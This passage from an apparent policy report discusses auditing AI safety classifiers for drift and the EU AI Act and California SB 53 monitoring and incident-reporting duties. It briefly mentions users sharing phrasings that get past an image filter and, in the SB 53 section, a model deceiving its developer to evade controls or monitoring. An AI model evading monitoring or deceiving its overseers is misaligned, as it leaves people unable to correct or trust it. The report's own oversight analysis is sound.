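Participants worried that human review could not keep pace with growing services. In a random audit, 10,000 labels estimate a miss rate about equally well whether they come from one million requests or one billion, but auditing becomes harder when growth adds new groups of users. If a service has 10 rules and operates in 20 languages, 10,000 labels provide only 50 for each combination of rule and language. An audit of 50 items that finds no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 6%, so the rule on account access could fail badly in Portuguese without the audit revealing it.

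Frequent model updates also require more labels, because each one needs a new reference period. If collecting and labelling the reference data takes three weeks and the supplier updates the model every month, the operator has a current reference for only about a week each month.

The cost of labelling limits what an operator can detect. At $30 an hour, repeating the earlier 500-hour audit every month would cost $180,000 a year. Participants said companies may have little reason to pay for monitoring if customers will not pay for it. They also had trouble hiring qualified people, and one warned that a shortage of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". For example, a team without a statistician might take a small clean audit as proof that an attack had stopped.

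Some organisations have no plan for responding to an alarm. One participant said it was unclear what to do when monitoring found an anomaly, and another asked who would be able to act on it. If the person who receives the alarm cannot pause the service or change a threshold, the failure continues while others decide. Operators can avoid some of this delay by choosing in advance who responds, how quickly, and what happens by default if nobody does. The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June 2026 shows why the default action matters.

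### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products and systems for certain uses, such as recruitment and education. This is the closest duty to measuring rule drift, but neither the Act nor the California law described below requires companies to measure rule drift as such.

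Those requirements include accuracy and robustness, so a provider may have to investigate some of the failures described here as rule drift. But Article 72 covers compliance with the Act rather than adherence, which is agreement with the company's own written policy. The Act does not specify an alarm, a sample size or a maximum detection delay. A general-purpose chatbot like the invented service would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 72 would not apply to it.

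Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes the definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A drop in a classifier's catch rate from 98% to 90% would not be reportable unless it led to one of these harms.

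The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text of the amended law, gives these deadlines:

| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| Death | 10 days after the company becomes aware |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after the company becomes aware |

Providers must report sooner if they establish a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They may send an incomplete report first. But every deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If a company takes eight weeks to notice a failure, those weeks do not count towards the deadline. The reporting rule therefore does not limit how long a provider can take to detect an incident, although Article 72 still requires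 the provider to collect performance data.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. If a provider removes instructions one at a time to find a fault, as described earlier, it should therefore work on a copy and preserve the original model, classifiers, thresholds and logs.

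### When the EU duties begin

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The regulation also requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. An introductory paragraph describes the template as voluntary.

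It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 take practical effect. The regulation does not postpone them by name, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, says they began to apply on that date to high-risk systems in some regulated products. But the regulation does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, so the two articles may have no systems to cover until those rules apply.

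An amended transitional rule exempts high-risk systems from the Act, apart from its prohibitions, if they are already on the market when the postponed rules take effect. A system loses this exemption if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption leaves out an important kind of rule drift. Suppose a company releases a recruitment system in 2026 and never changes its design. By 2029, applicants have learned which phrases earn a high score, and the system no longer selects the people it was meant to select. The monitoring duty might never apply, because the system's design has not changed.

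### General-purpose models and misuse

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission (2025) left this reporting duty out of its draft guidance on incidents with high-risk systems. Article 55 does not require providers to repeat a fixed test on live traffic or publish a miss rate.

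The July regulation also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The office can order a company it supervises to keep data needed to check compliance. Such an order could preserve evidence after an alarm, but could not recover conversations the company had already deleted.

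The closest thing to a duty to respond to adversarial adaptation applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If it is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible that a system will generate such material, a provider may not put it on the market without reasonable safeguards that prevent this and correct observed or reported misuse. The regulation's introduction says that misuse includes getting round the safeguards, and that the correction should be reasonable for the system and how the provider distributes it, including as open source.

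A provider would therefore have to respond if users shared a phrasing that got past its image filter. The duty to correct covers misuse that someone has observed or reported, and the regulation does not require random audits of requests that the filter allowed. It suggests abuse detection as one safeguard, along with refusal training and content filters.

### Incident reporting in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

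The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The email thefts in the invented service would fall far below that level, even if its classifier missed them all.

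Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They decide much of its content themselves, but if they commit to regular audits of their safety rules, they must carry them out. As in the EU, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that audits less often may have fewer incidents to report.
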